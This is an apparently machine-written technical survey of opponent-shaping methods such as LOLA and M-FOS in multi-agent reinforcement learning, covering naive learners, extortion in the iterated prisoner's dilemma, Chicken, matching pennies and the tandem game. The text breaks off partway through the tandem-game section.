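# Learning-aware gradient methods in multi-agent training: exploiting naive learners and being exploited in turn

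## Background: independent learners in repeated games

Learning-aware gradient methods train an agent alongside other agents that are also learning. An ordinary learning algorithm adjusts its agent's behaviour to what the others are currently doing. A learning-aware algorithm also predicts how the others will adjust, and changes its agent's behaviour partly to influence that adjustment. Researchers call this shaping, or opponent shaping, where "opponent" means any other player, including one with partly shared interests.

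Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced LOLA, the best-known method of this kind, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017 preprint, 2018 conference paper). They claimed that LOLA earns more than an ordinary learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game, and that a more elaborate version of LOLA gains nothing by trying to exploit the original. Judging these claims takes some knowledge of the ordinary learner, the games, and what "exploit" means.

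### The naive learner

An agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The policy's parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities. There may be only five, as in the simplest games below, or they may be all the weights of a neural network. The agent receives a reward in every round. Its discounted return is the sum of these rewards, with a reward t rounds ahead weighted by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1 (0.96 in most of the prisoner's dilemma experiments), so later rewards count for less. Most published scores are averages per round, obtained by multiplying the return by 1 − γ.

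With two agents, the expected return of agent 1 depends on both sets of parameters, so write it V₁(θ₁, θ₂). The gradient of V₁ with respect to θ₁ is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which V₁ would rise if agent 1 nudged that parameter upward. Gradient ascent means taking a small step in the direction of those slopes, playing with the new policy, and repeating:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

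Here δ is the step size and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to agent 1's own parameters. Foerster and colleagues call an agent that follows this rule a naive learner. It is naive because it treats θ₂ as a constant, when agent 2 is at the same time updating θ₂ by the same kind of step on its own return V₂, in a direction that depends on θ₁. When every agent in a game is naive, researchers call this independent learning.

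### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The LOLA experiments use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. In a single-round game, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them −1 each instead of −2.

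The iterated game repeats this round indefinitely, so players can react to earlier rounds. A memory-one policy reacts only to the last round. It consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one each for the rounds after CC, CD, DC and DD (own move first). Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player gets no advantage from remembering more than its opponent does, so for any longer-memory strategy, some memory-one strategy achieves the same result against a memory-one player.

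Tit-for-tat, the most famous memory-one policy, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Its five probabilities are 1 for the opening and 1, 0, 1, 0 for the four outcomes. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) attributes its appeal partly to the fact that if one player commits to tit-for-tat, the other does best by cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players earn −1 each per round, and two unconditional defectors earn −2 each. Both pairs are equilibria of the iterated game, along with infinitely many others, so knowing the equilibria is not enough to predict where a pair of learners will end up.

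The game has a further convenience for research, which is that no one has to play it. Two memory-one policies fix the probability of each of the four outcomes in the first round, which form a vector p₀. They also fix the probability of moving from any outcome to any other, which form a four-by-four matrix P. After t further rounds the outcome probabilities are p₀ᵀPᵗ. Weighting each round by γᵗ and adding up gives a geometric series with a closed form:

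V₁ = p₀ᵀ (I − γP)⁻¹ r₁, with r₁ = (−1, −3, 0, −2)

where I is the identity matrix and r₁ lists agent 1's payoffs after CC, CD, DC and DD. This is a smooth function of the ten probabilities involved. A computer can evaluate it exactly, and can do the same for its first, second and third derivatives. Learning-aware methods need those higher derivatives, and estimates of them from actual play are noisy, so most of the clean results about LOLA come from this game.

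### Where two naive learners end up

Naive learners end up defecting. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of them with exact gradients and reported an average reward of −1.98 per step at the end of training, against −2 for permanent mutual defection. The standard deviation was 0.14, which is what 49 runs at −2 and one at −1 would produce, so one pair may have learned to cooperate. The average was again −1.98 when they estimated the gradients from played episodes.

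Later experiments support this number. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) reports −1.98 for the same pairing, and *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) reports the same value from re-running the experiment with the original payoffs.

The cause is visible in a simplified version of the game that Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, analysed. Their players react only to the other's last move and ignore their own. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. The table above fits this pattern with c = 1 and b = 2, since a switch from defection to cooperation always costs the switcher one point and always gives the other player two. Now let r be the co-player's degree of reciprocity: how much likelier it is to cooperate after a cooperation than after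 a defection. One more unit of cooperation costs the learner c and brings back b·r. The naive gradient therefore points towards cooperation if r is above c/b, which is one half here, and towards defection if r is below it. (Discounting at 0.96 raises the threshold only slightly, to about 0.52.)

A random starting policy seldom meets that threshold. If one draws the two reaction probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, their difference exceeds one half in one case out of eight. So most naive learners begin with a partner who does not reciprocate enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and they reduce their own cooperation. The naive gradient treats r as fixed, even though the partner's reciprocity is learned and the learner's own policy could influence it.

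Naive learners do not always end up in mutual defection, however. Wolfe and Plotkin also simulated populations of 2,500 naive learners in which everyone plays everyone. When all had the same learning rate (their name for the step size), the population converged on unconditional defection. When the rates varied widely between individuals, it approached generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection, and payoffs came close to the best possible. The slow learners had stayed highly reciprocal long enough for cooperation to become advantageous. The −1.98 is a baseline for pairs of similar learners from random starting points, which is the comparison the LOLA experiments make.

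### Three other games

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins a point if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds. Naive learners do not settle at this equilibrium in the repeated game. In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, they drifted into nearly deterministic policies that were easy to beat, and their returns averaged zero but varied widely.

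In Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each may swerve or go straight. In Lu and colleagues' version, both drivers get 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. In Lee and colleagues' version, a crash scores only one point less than swerving alone, so Chicken scores from the two papers are not comparable.

Lerer and Peysakhovich devised the Coin Game, which adapts the prisoner's dilemma to a small grid where a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two equally quick players who take coins of either colour average zero, while two who take only their own colour both average above zero. Players trained selfishly learn to take both colours. The policies are neural networks and no formula gives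 the return, so learners must estimate their gradients from play.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson discovered that a fixed memory-one strategy can reward cooperation while giving its user a larger share of the gains, unlike tit-for-tat, which splits them equally. Such an extortionate strategy guarantees that its user's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff is a chosen multiple of the other player's surplus, whatever the other player does. The other player can raise its own score only by cooperating more, and every such improvement raises the extortioner's score by a larger amount.

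A case with the payoffs above shows how this works. Take the undiscounted game, where scores are long-run averages and the opening move does not matter, and let the extortioner cooperate with probabilities 4/5, 0, 4/5, 0 after CC, CD, DC and DD. This is tit-for-tat with one change: it returns a cooperation only four times in five. Suppose the other player cooperates in a share y of all rounds. The extortioner then cooperates in 0.8y of them. Relative to −2, a player gains two points whenever the other cooperates and loses one whenever it cooperates itself. So the surpluses are

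- extortioner: 2y − 0.8y = 1.2y
- other player: 2(0.8y) − y = 0.6y

The ratio is two to one for every y above zero. The other player's best reply is to always cooperate, which earns it −1.4 per round and the extortioner −0.8. Permanent defection would give both players −2 per round.

The same arithmetic limits how much an extortioner can take. If the strategy returned every cooperation, it would be tit-for-tat and the surpluses would be equal. If it returned only half of them, the other player's surplus would be zero, so that player would gain nothing by cooperating. The naive gradient changes sign at the same threshold of one half. An extortioner with a reciprocity of 0.8 is above the threshold, so a naive learner playing against it moves towards full cooperation and therefore towards the unequal split.

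Press and Dyson observed this in simulations with different payoffs and an extortion factor of 5. Their adapting player took small steps that raised its own score, and in every run it ended at the point where the extortioner's score was highest. They had strong numerical evidence that this happens generally, but no proof.

Extortion works only if the other player gives in. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) notes that either the extortioner earns more than the other player or both get the mutual-defection payoff. When two copies of the strategy above play each other, each returns only four fifths of the other's cooperation, so cooperation shrinks to zero and both end with a payoff of −2.

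Press and Dyson derived such strategies algebraically; later work found that a learning algorithm can arrive at them by itself.

### Two senses of exploitation

Papers on opponent shaping use "exploit" to mean either that an agent takes the larger share of a gain both players make, or that it leaves the other player worse off than they would have been without the agent. The extortioner above takes the larger share. Whether it also harms its partner depends on the baseline, because the partner's payoff of −1.4 is worse than the −1 it could have got against tit-for-tat but better than the −2 of mutual defection.

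In the experiments, the baseline for a naive learner is its score against another naive learner, about −1.98. By this standard, LOLA takes the larger share without harming the naive learner. In the 2017 paper, a naive learner earned −1.54 against LOLA, which earned −1.28. Lu and colleagues report that their own method, M-FOS, which plans over many of the opponent's updates, left the naive learner with −2.14. No fixed extortionate strategy could have done that, because extortion never leaves the other player with less than the mutual-defection payoff of −2. A score below −2 requires a shaper that keeps changing its policy faster than the naive learner can adapt.

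The two senses of exploitation differ only in games where the players have a joint gain to divide. Matching pennies has no joint gain, so the other player loses whatever a shaper wins. In Chicken, a driver who frightens the other into swerving gains one point compared with both swerving, and the other driver loses one. In the prisoner's dilemma, naive learners do so badly against each other that a shaper can keep most of the improvement and still leave a naive learner better off than before.

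## LOLA against a naive learner

Two naive learners usually fail to cooperate because each treats the other's reciprocity as fixed, although its own behaviour could increase it. Foerster and colleagues designed LOLA to use that influence. A LOLA agent computes the learning step a naive opponent is about to take, and updates its own policy partly to steer that step to its own advantage.

### The update, step by step

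Let agent 1 be the LOLA agent and agent 2 the naive learner. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2's next step will be

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

The number η is the look-ahead rate, meaning the step size that agent 1 assumes agent 2 will use. Agent 1 then tries to increase its own return as it will stand after that step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates this by the present return plus the step times the slope of V₁ in agent 2's parameters:

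V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The added product is how much agent 1 stands to gain or lose from agent 2's learning. It is positive if agent 2 is about to move in a direction that benefits agent 1.

Agent 1 now differentiates the whole expression with respect to θ₁. Its parameters enter in three places: in V₁ itself, in the slope ∇₂V₁, and in the step Δθ₂, since agent 2's gradient depends on how agent 1 plays. Putting in the naive step for Δθ₂ gives a sum of three terms:

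- the naive gradient, ∇₁V₁
- an anticipation term, η (∇₁∇₂V₁) ∇₂V₂
- a shaping term, η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

(The names of the last two follow Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, who labels them "anticipate" and "shape".)

The shaping term is the product of the mixed second derivative ∇₁∇₂V₂ and the gradient ∇₂V₁. The mixed derivative is a matrix with one row for each parameter of agent 1 and one column for each parameter of agent 2, so it is five by five for memory-one policies. Each entry gives the change in one component of agent 2's gradient, ∇₂V₂, when agent 1 slightly changes one of its own parameters. The matrix therefore measures how much agent 1 can influence what agent 2 learns. The gradient ∇₂V₁ lists how much agent 1 would gain from a change in each of agent 2's parameters.

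Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term. Their rule is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

with δ the agent's own step size. Their reason was that LOLA is about shaping the direction of the other agent's learning, and they left the effect of the missing term to future work. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, put it back, and mention that a later sampled version of LOLA also contains it. So "LOLA" in the literature can mean either rule, and an example below shows that they can lead to different bargains.

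Letcher and colleagues also noticed that the derivation gets the timing slightly wrong. It treats agent 2's next step as a response to the θ₁ that agent 1 is choosing now. But the agents update simultaneously, so agent 2's next step responds to the old θ₁, and the new one can influence only the step after that.

### Anticipating a step without trying to change it

Methods that predict the other player's learning step existed before 2017. Zhang and Lesser's *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (2010) proposed an agent that predicts the other player's policy after a short gradient step and computes its own gradient against that prediction. Because the agent treats the predicted step as a constant when it differentiates, its rule adds an anticipation term to the naive gradient but no shaping term. Foerster and colleagues' rule adds only the shaping term, so the two rules share nothing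 beyond the naive gradient.

Zhang and Lesser wanted a learning method that is stable in matching pennies, where plain gradient learners are not. They proved that in games with two players and two actions, predicting the opponent's policy a short enough distance ahead makes the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, even if only one player predicts and the other uses plain gradient ascent. If the prediction goes too far ahead, the players can end up at a point that is not an equilibrium.

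In the prisoner's dilemma, however, agents can converge to an equilibrium in which both defect. Letcher and colleagues ran the 2010 rule, which they call LookAhead, in the iterated game, and its agents mostly defected, while LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. An agent that correctly predicts its partner is about to defect more has no reason to cooperate unless it also calculates that its own policy could change what the partner learns to do.

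### A dilemma without leverage

Take the prisoner's dilemma played once, where agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. With the payoffs used so far, the expected returns are

V₁ = −2 − p + 2q

V₂ = −2 − q + 2p

Agent 2's gradient is −1 for every value of p, so agent 1 cannot influence agent 2's learning step, even though it would gain two points if agent 2 switched from defecting to cooperating. The mixed second derivative of V₂ is zero, so the shaping term is zero. The mixed second derivative of V₁ is also zero, so the anticipation term is zero too. A LOLA agent, a Zhang–Lesser agent and a naive learner therefore take the same steps here, and all end up defecting. A larger look-ahead rate would not change this, because it only multiplies terms that are zero.

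### The same dilemma with a conditional policy

Agent 1's behaviour can also depend on agent 2's. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability b + r·q, where b is its unconditional cooperation, r is its reciprocity and q is the rate at which agent 2 cooperates. This can represent the undiscounted repeated game, where agent 1 is a shaper that cooperates with probability b after agent 2 defects and b + r after agent 2 cooperates, and agent 2 is a learner with constant q. The extortioner in the background section had b = 0 and r = 0.8. Hutter studied a similar one-shot dilemma in which each agent can predict the other's choice and respond to the prediction.

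Replacing p by b + r·q gives

V₁ = −2 − b + (2 − r)q

V₂ = −2 + 2b + (2r − 1)q

The learner's gradient is now 2r − 1. The shaper controls r, and the gradient points towards cooperation when r is above the familiar threshold of one half. The gradient does not depend on b, the shaper's unconditional cooperation. The shaper loses a point per round by cooperating unconditionally and does not change the learner's incentives, so a LOLA agent reduces b to zero, just as a naive one would. From here on, b is zero.

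For r, the naive gradient is −q: reciprocating is expensive, and more so the more often there is a cooperation to return. The shaping term multiplies the value of the learner's cooperation to the shaper, 2 − r, by the mixed derivative, 2, and by η. The LOLA gradient on r is therefore

−q + 2η(2 − r)

Suppose the learner always cooperates (q = 1) and r is 0.6. The shaper then gets −0.6 per round and the learner −1.8. Compared with the −2 each would get from mutual defection, the shaper gains 1.4 and the learner 0.2, a split of seven to one. A naive agent in the shaper's place would follow only the gradient of its own payoff with respect to r, which is −1, and cut r further. Once r fell below one half, the learner would start to defect and cooperation would collapse. The shaping term adds 2.8η to the gradient, which cancels the −1 and holds r in place if η is about 0.36.

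The look-ahead rate thus settles the terms of the bargain. If the learner cooperates fully, the gradient on r is zero at r = 2 − 1/(2η), and this gives a resting point between one half and one for η between 1/3 and 1/2. With a smaller η, the shaper will not reciprocate enough to keep the learner at full cooperation. The pair then circles in towards r = 0.5 with the learner cooperating in a share 3η of rounds. Working this out for a few values gives:

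| Look-ahead rate η | Shaper's reciprocity r | Learner's cooperation q | Shaper's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −1.10 | −2.00 |
| 0.35 | 0.57 | 1 | −0.57 | −1.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.75 | −1.50 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The shaper's payoff is highest at η = 1/3, where it gets −0.5 and the learner gets the −2 it would have had anyway. A larger η makes the shaper look further ahead but lowers its payoff. At η = 0.35 it becomes a harsh extortioner, and at η = 0.5 it plays tit-for-tat and splits the gain equally.

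On the way there, the shaper reciprocates more while the learner still has to be induced to cooperate, and less afterwards. In a run that starts with r = 0.3 and q = 0.5, η is 0.35 and both agents take real steps of 0.1 times their gradients. At first the learner cooperates less, since r is below the threshold. The shaper raises r past one half after three steps and to a fairly generous 0.85 after thirteen. By the sixteenth step the learner cooperates all the time and earns −1.37. The shaper is by then lowering r, because reciprocating reduces its payoff more when q is higher, and it continues until r is 0.57 and the learner earns −1.86.

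This arithmetic rests on a mistake in the shaper's forecast. A learner with q = 1 cannot cooperate any more, yet the formula still includes a step of η(2r − 1) beyond that point, and the shaper keeps giving up payoff to induce it. If the shaper capped its forecast at q = 1, the shaping term would vanish whenever r was above one half and the learner was already cooperating fully. The shaper would then cut r down to the threshold, and would never settle at tit-for-tat however large η was. In this example, at least, the fair outcome exists only because the shaper overestimates how much further generosity will increase the learner's cooperation.

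Published experiments fall between the capped and uncapped cases. Their policies pass each parameter through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 and flattens at both ends. With this parameterization, the shaping term in this example is multiplied by [q(1 − q)]², which is 1/16 at q = 0.5 but less than 1/120 at q = 0.9. The shaper's influence fades smoothly as the learner approaches full cooperation, while the naive pull towards lower r remains. Changing only how the policy is parameterized can therefore change the outcome of the same game. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* partly attributes LOLA's frequent failure to learn reciprocity with neural network policies to this sensitivity.

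The dropped anticipation term also matters here. For r it equals −η(2r − 1), because reciprocating will reduce the shaper's payoff more if the learner is about to cooperate more. With this term restored and no cap, η = 0.35 leads to an r of 0.54 instead of 0.57, and the shaper reaches tit-for-tat at η = 1 instead of 0.5. Leaving the term out therefore made Foerster and colleagues' agent more generous than its stated objective implies.

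### Results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues used exact derivatives and a step size of 0.5 in the full iterated game. Their LOLA agent earned −1.28 per round and the naive learner −1.54, while two naive learners playing each other in the same experiments earned −1.99 each.

Relative to that baseline, the LOLA agent gained 0.71 and the naive learner 0.45, so the LOLA agent received about three fifths of the joint gain. The naive learner would have earned more by switching to LOLA, since two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each.

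Two later groups repeated the comparison. Lu and colleagues, whose result appears in the table below, trained batches of 4,096 policy pairs for 100 updates. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, trained 1,024 pairs for 300 updates.

| Experiment | LOLA | Naive learner facing LOLA | Naive learner facing another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | −1.28 | −1.54 | −1.99 |
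| Lu and colleagues | −1.30 | −1.52 | −1.98 |
| Cooijmans and colleagues | −1.36 | −1.38 | −1.99 |

All three groups found an improvement over mutual defection, and its total size hardly varies. The evidence that LOLA gets the larger share is weaker. Its advantage is clear in the first two experiments but shrinks to 0.02 in the third, with standard errors of 0.01 on each score. Cooijmans and colleagues do not comment on the difference. They used Lu and colleagues' policies and starting distribution and rescaled their step sizes to match earlier work, so the most visible change is the longer training, though it is unclear whether this explains the smaller advantage.

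The gap between −1.28 and −1.54 does not establish that LOLA extorted the naive learner, because both figures are averages over many runs. If six runs in ten ended in mutual cooperation and the rest in mutual defection, both players would average −1.4 without any extortion, and adding a few lopsided runs would produce the published gap. A successful extortioner facing a fully cooperative partner would also earn more than −1, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and Lu and colleagues report that LOLA did not average better than −1 against any opponent in their experiments. They describe their own M-FOS as the first learning algorithm to discover extortion.

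There is some evidence that LOLA can extort a naive learner if it looks far enough ahead. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) froze a policy that LOLA had found with 20 look-ahead steps instead of one, then trained a new naive learner against it. The naive learner ended up cooperating on unequal terms. The ordinary one-step version gets a milder advantage, even though, as Lu and colleagues point out, it has a perfect model of how its opponent learns. They suspect that its short horizon is the reason, since M-FOS, which looks further ahead, earned −0.51 against the same kind of learner.

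The comparison has become a standard test. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) uses it for agents built on language models, pairing a shaper with a naive learner and using two naive learners as the baseline.

### Games in which the naive learner loses

In Chicken, a LOLA agent leaves a naive learner worse off than another naive learner would. Lu and colleagues measured payoffs per round of 0.94 for LOLA and −0.97 for the naive learner, while two naive learners averaged about zero. The naive learner's payoff is close to that of a driver who swerves every time while the other goes straight, which is the worst result short of crashing. Cooijmans and colleagues found the same pattern at less than half the size, with 0.38 for LOLA and −0.40 for the naive learner. They used a much smaller step size because the payoffs in this game are so large.

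The shaping term explains why. Let p and q be the two drivers' probabilities of swerving. With Lu and colleagues' payoffs, the naive learner's gradient is 99 − 100p, so the less agent 1 swerves, the more strongly the learner is drawn to swerving. Leverage exists here even in a single round, without any conditional policy. Agent 1 profits when the other driver swerves, so its shaping term, −100η(101 − 100p), always points towards going straight. When both drivers swerve half the time, the naive gradient is +49 and the shaping term is −5,100η. A look-ahead rate of 0.01 is already enough to turn the agent round. This fits what Lu and colleagues saw in the repeated game, where LOLA went straight with high probability after a single update from most random starting policies. (The consequences when both drivers use LOLA are easy to imagine.)

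In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper can get the learner to cooperate only by making cooperation more rewarding for it, while in Chicken the shaper gets the learner to yield by making the alternative terrible. The update rule is the same in both games and gives no weight to the other player's welfare, so whether the naive learner benefits depends on how the game allows the shaper to influence it.

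Hutter gives a case in which the threat favours a fairer split. A proposer divides 10 dollars either evenly or 8 to 2 in its own favour, and the responder can reject an uneven offer, which leaves both with nothing. Two dollars are better than none, so a naive responder learns to accept. But the proposer's gradient towards even offers is proportional to 5 − 8a, where a is the probability that the responder accepts an uneven offer, so the proposer learns to make even offers when a is below 5/8. With a look-ahead rate of 1, Hutter found regions in which the responder's LOLA gradient points towards rejection. There, the responder gives up some money now to make even offers more profitable for the proposer than uneven ones.

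In matching pennies, LOLA gains nothing measurable from a naive learner. Lu and colleagues report 0.02 per round in its favour and Cooijmans and colleagues 0.03 against it, with a standard error of 0.02. LOLA can influence the learner's next step in this game too, but it can't profit from that step. Whatever one player wins, the other loses, so the learner's step is bound to hurt agent 1, and agent 1 can only reduce the harm from any single step. In the one-round version, where p is agent 1's probability of heads, the shaping term is −8η(2p − 1), which pulls p back towards even odds. Lu and colleagues observed this drift in the repeated game, where LOLA approached the equilibrium, at which its expected payoff is zero whatever its opponent plays. Their M-FOS kept leading the naive learner into exploitable policies and won 0.20 per round.

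### Conditions for the gain

LOLA's advantage over a naive learner depends mainly on whether a change in the LOLA agent's policy changes the learner's incentives. It does in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, because the agent can condition its moves on the learner's earlier ones, but it does not in the one-shot game. The agent's policy class must therefore allow such conditioning, since an agent that could choose only a fixed rate of cooperation would not change the learner's incentives even in the iterated game.

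LOLA's opponent must also be learning, roughly by following its own gradient. In the example with r and q, if the other player always cooperates and never changes, a naive agent would lower r to zero and collect 0 per round. A LOLA agent with a look-ahead rate of 0.5 or more would stay at r = 1 and collect −1 per round, because it would be trying to influence a player that does not respond. The opponent need not follow its gradient exactly, though. Foerster and colleagues also ran LOLA in a round-robin against four older algorithms, including two forms of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of following the gradient of the return. LOLA had the highest average return in the iterated dilemma, although its forecasts cannot have been exactly right for those opponents.

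The look-ahead rate need not equal the learner's true step size, but it cannot be arbitrary. Hutter explains that a rate far below the true one makes the agent practically naive. A rate far above it amounts to looking several steps ahead along a straight line, and the forecast goes wrong because the learner's gradient will have changed direction by then. In his experiments, which paired LOLA agents with each other, a rate of about three times the true step size worked best.

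Choosing a sensible rate is harder than this suggests, because its effect depends on the scale of the payoffs. The naive gradient is proportional to the payoffs, whereas the shaping term contains a product of two payoffs. Multiplying all payoffs by ten therefore makes the shaping term ten times as large relative to the naive gradient, although the game is strategically the same. Cooijmans and colleagues used average payoffs per round where earlier papers had used discounted sums, which are 25 times larger at a discount factor of 0.96, so they had to make their learning rates 25 times larger to match. They call LOLA's step size hard to interpret, since its effect also depends on the policy parameterisation.

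Finally, to compute the shaping term, the LOLA agent needs the learner's current parameters and payoffs, and the exact version also needs a formula for both returns. The agent had all of this in the experiments above. Foerster and colleagues showed that an agent can instead estimate the other player's parameters from its observed moves, with some loss of performance, but their estimator still uses the other player's rewards. The naive learner needs only its own return and its gradient, so part of LOLA's advantage in these comparisons comes from having more information.

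## Two LOLA agents against each other

When two LOLA agents train together, each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner, but in the iterated prisoner's dilemma the mistake does little harm. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 such pairs with exact gradients. The agents earned −1.06 per round on average, close to the −1 of permanent mutual cooperation, and played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases.

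The 81% is hard to interpret because the same measure has naive learners playing tit-for-tat in 20.8% of cases, yet they earn −1.98. If a fifth of the naive pairs had been reciprocating, their average would have been about −1.8. The reward is the better guide. The LOLA agents' average of −1.06 is what 47 cooperating pairs and three defecting ones would produce. Lu and colleagues later measured −1.09 over a much larger batch of pairs.

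What two LOLA agents learn depends on the settings. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found that LOLA pairs defect at a look-ahead rate of 0.03 and learn tit-for-tat at a rate of 1. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* varied the reward for cooperating relative to defecting. Its tabular LOLA agents, which have one parameter per remembered outcome, always found tit-for-tat once tuned, as long as there was any reward for cooperating. LOLA agents with neural network policies failed to find it when that reward was low, and those with a third parameterisation never found it.

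### Why mutual shaping can end in reciprocity

The earlier example paired a shaper with a learner that cooperated at a constant rate. Now let both agents react to each other. Agent 1 cooperates with probability b₁ after the other's defection and b₁ + r₁ after its cooperation, and agent 2 does the same with b₂ and r₂. In the undiscounted game, the naive gradient on agent 1's reciprocity is

q₂(2r₂ − 1) / (1 − r₁r₂)

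where q₂ is the rate at which agent 2 cooperates. Each extra cooperation that agent 1 returns costs it one point and brings back 2r₂ through agent 2's own reciprocity. (The denominator adds up the further echoes.) The constant learner had r₂ = 0, which made reciprocating a pure expense. Against a partner with r₂ above one half, reciprocating pays for itself.

In this model, the shaping term on r₁ is positive as long as neither agent's reciprocity is negative. So when two LOLA agents start with low reciprocity, the naive gradient lowers r and the shaping term raises it. If the look-ahead rate is large enough for the shaping term to outweigh the naive gradient, both agents' reciprocity rises past one half, and from then on the naive gradient also raises r. A shaper facing a constant learner could then profit by cutting its reciprocity again, but against another LOLA agent it would lose more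 than it saved.

Meulemans and colleagues attribute LOLA's cooperation to the same two forces. The prospect of shaping the other agent moves a defector towards extortion, and playing against an extortioner that does not give way then moves it towards cooperation. They add that with many look-ahead steps only the first force remains, so the agents learn to extort.

The model does not single out tit-for-tat, because once r₂ is above one half the naive gradient also raises b₁, the willingness to cooperate after a defection. This can undermine cooperation, as Hutter observed in a one-shot dilemma with mutual prediction when he started pairs of agents close to a policy much like tit-for-tat. Naive pairs cooperated for a few hundred steps and then began to fail, while LOLA pairs kept cooperating for all 1,000. Against an almost perfect reciprocator, unconditional cooperation does slightly better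 than reciprocity because it never triggers retaliation. A naive agent therefore drifts toward unconditional cooperation, which removes its partner's reason to cooperate. LOLA's shaping term counteracts this drift.

Hutter also tested whether one LOLA agent could outscore another by assuming a larger learning step. It could not in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation scores 30. An agent with a look-ahead rate of 3 averaged 29.4, while its opponent, with a rate of 1, averaged 29.6.

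### Matching pennies

LOLA pairs also do well in repeated matching pennies. Foerster and colleagues found that they reached the 50/50 equilibrium in 98.8% of cases, while naive pairs never did. The standard deviation of the reward was 0.02 for LOLA and 0.37 for naive learners. One interpretation they offer is that a LOLA agent anticipates that exploiting an opponent that favors one side would bring a gain now but make the agent easier to exploit after the opponent's next step.

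A simpler explanation follows from the formulas. In a two-player zero-sum game V₂ = −V₁, and substituting this into the anticipation term and the shaping term turns both into

−η (∇₁∇₂V₁) ∇₂V₁

Foerster and colleagues' LOLA, which keeps only the shaping term, is therefore the same rule here as Zhang and Lesser's policy prediction, at least to first order. Zhang and Lesser had already proved that their rule converges in one-round games of this kind. The good result in matching pennies is evidence that anticipating an opponent's step stabilises learning, but we can learn little from it about what shaping adds.

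This result also holds only for moderate look-ahead rates. At a look-ahead rate of 10, most LOLA pairs failed to converge in Willi and colleagues' one-round version.

### Chicken

In Chicken, two LOLA agents usually crash. Lu and colleagues report an average payoff of −85.96 per round for each driver. A crash gives each driver −100, and the two drivers' payoffs add up to zero in every other outcome, so they crashed in about 86% of rounds.

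A LOLA driver gains by going straight against a naive driver, who learns to swerve, but two LOLA drivers both go straight, each waiting for the other to swerve. In the one-round version, once both are certain to go straight, the naive gradient is +99 towards swerving. The shaping term is −10,100η, where η is the look-ahead rate. It is negative because each driver predicts that staying on course will make the other swerve at its next step. When η is above about 0.01, the shaping term outweighs the naive gradient and neither driver swerves. The prediction is wrong at every step, but the update rule doesn't compare predictions with what the other agent then did.

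How often LOLA agents crash depends on details of the update rule. Willi and colleagues used the same payoffs and found that, at high look-ahead rates, LOLA agents crash if they use the Taylor expansion but swerve if they directly differentiate the return after the opponent's step. Hutter found a similar contrast with milder payoffs. A plausible reason is that the Taylor expansion extrapolates the benefit of intimidation linearly, while the direct version accounts for the fact that the other driver's probability of swerving cannot exceed 1. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the formula Lu and colleagues give for their LOLA agents also has no Taylor expansion, and those agents crashed.

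Unequal look-ahead rates matter more here than in the prisoner's dilemma. In Hutter's version, a driver who goes straight against one who swerves gets 40, and the other gets 0. A LOLA agent with a rate of 3 averaged 33 against one with a rate of 1, which averaged under 10. But an agent with a rate of 10 averaged 1 against the agent with a rate of 3, so a higher rate is not always an advantage.

### The tandem game

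Letcher and colleagues devised a game simple enough to show the same failure in a few lines of algebra. Two riders sit on a tandem facing in opposite directions and apply forces x and y to their pedals, where a negative force means pedalling backwards. The tandem moves well only if x is close to −y, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they try to make as small as possible, are

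L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

The joint loss is 2s² − 2s, where s = x + y. Its minimum is −0.5, at s = 1/2.

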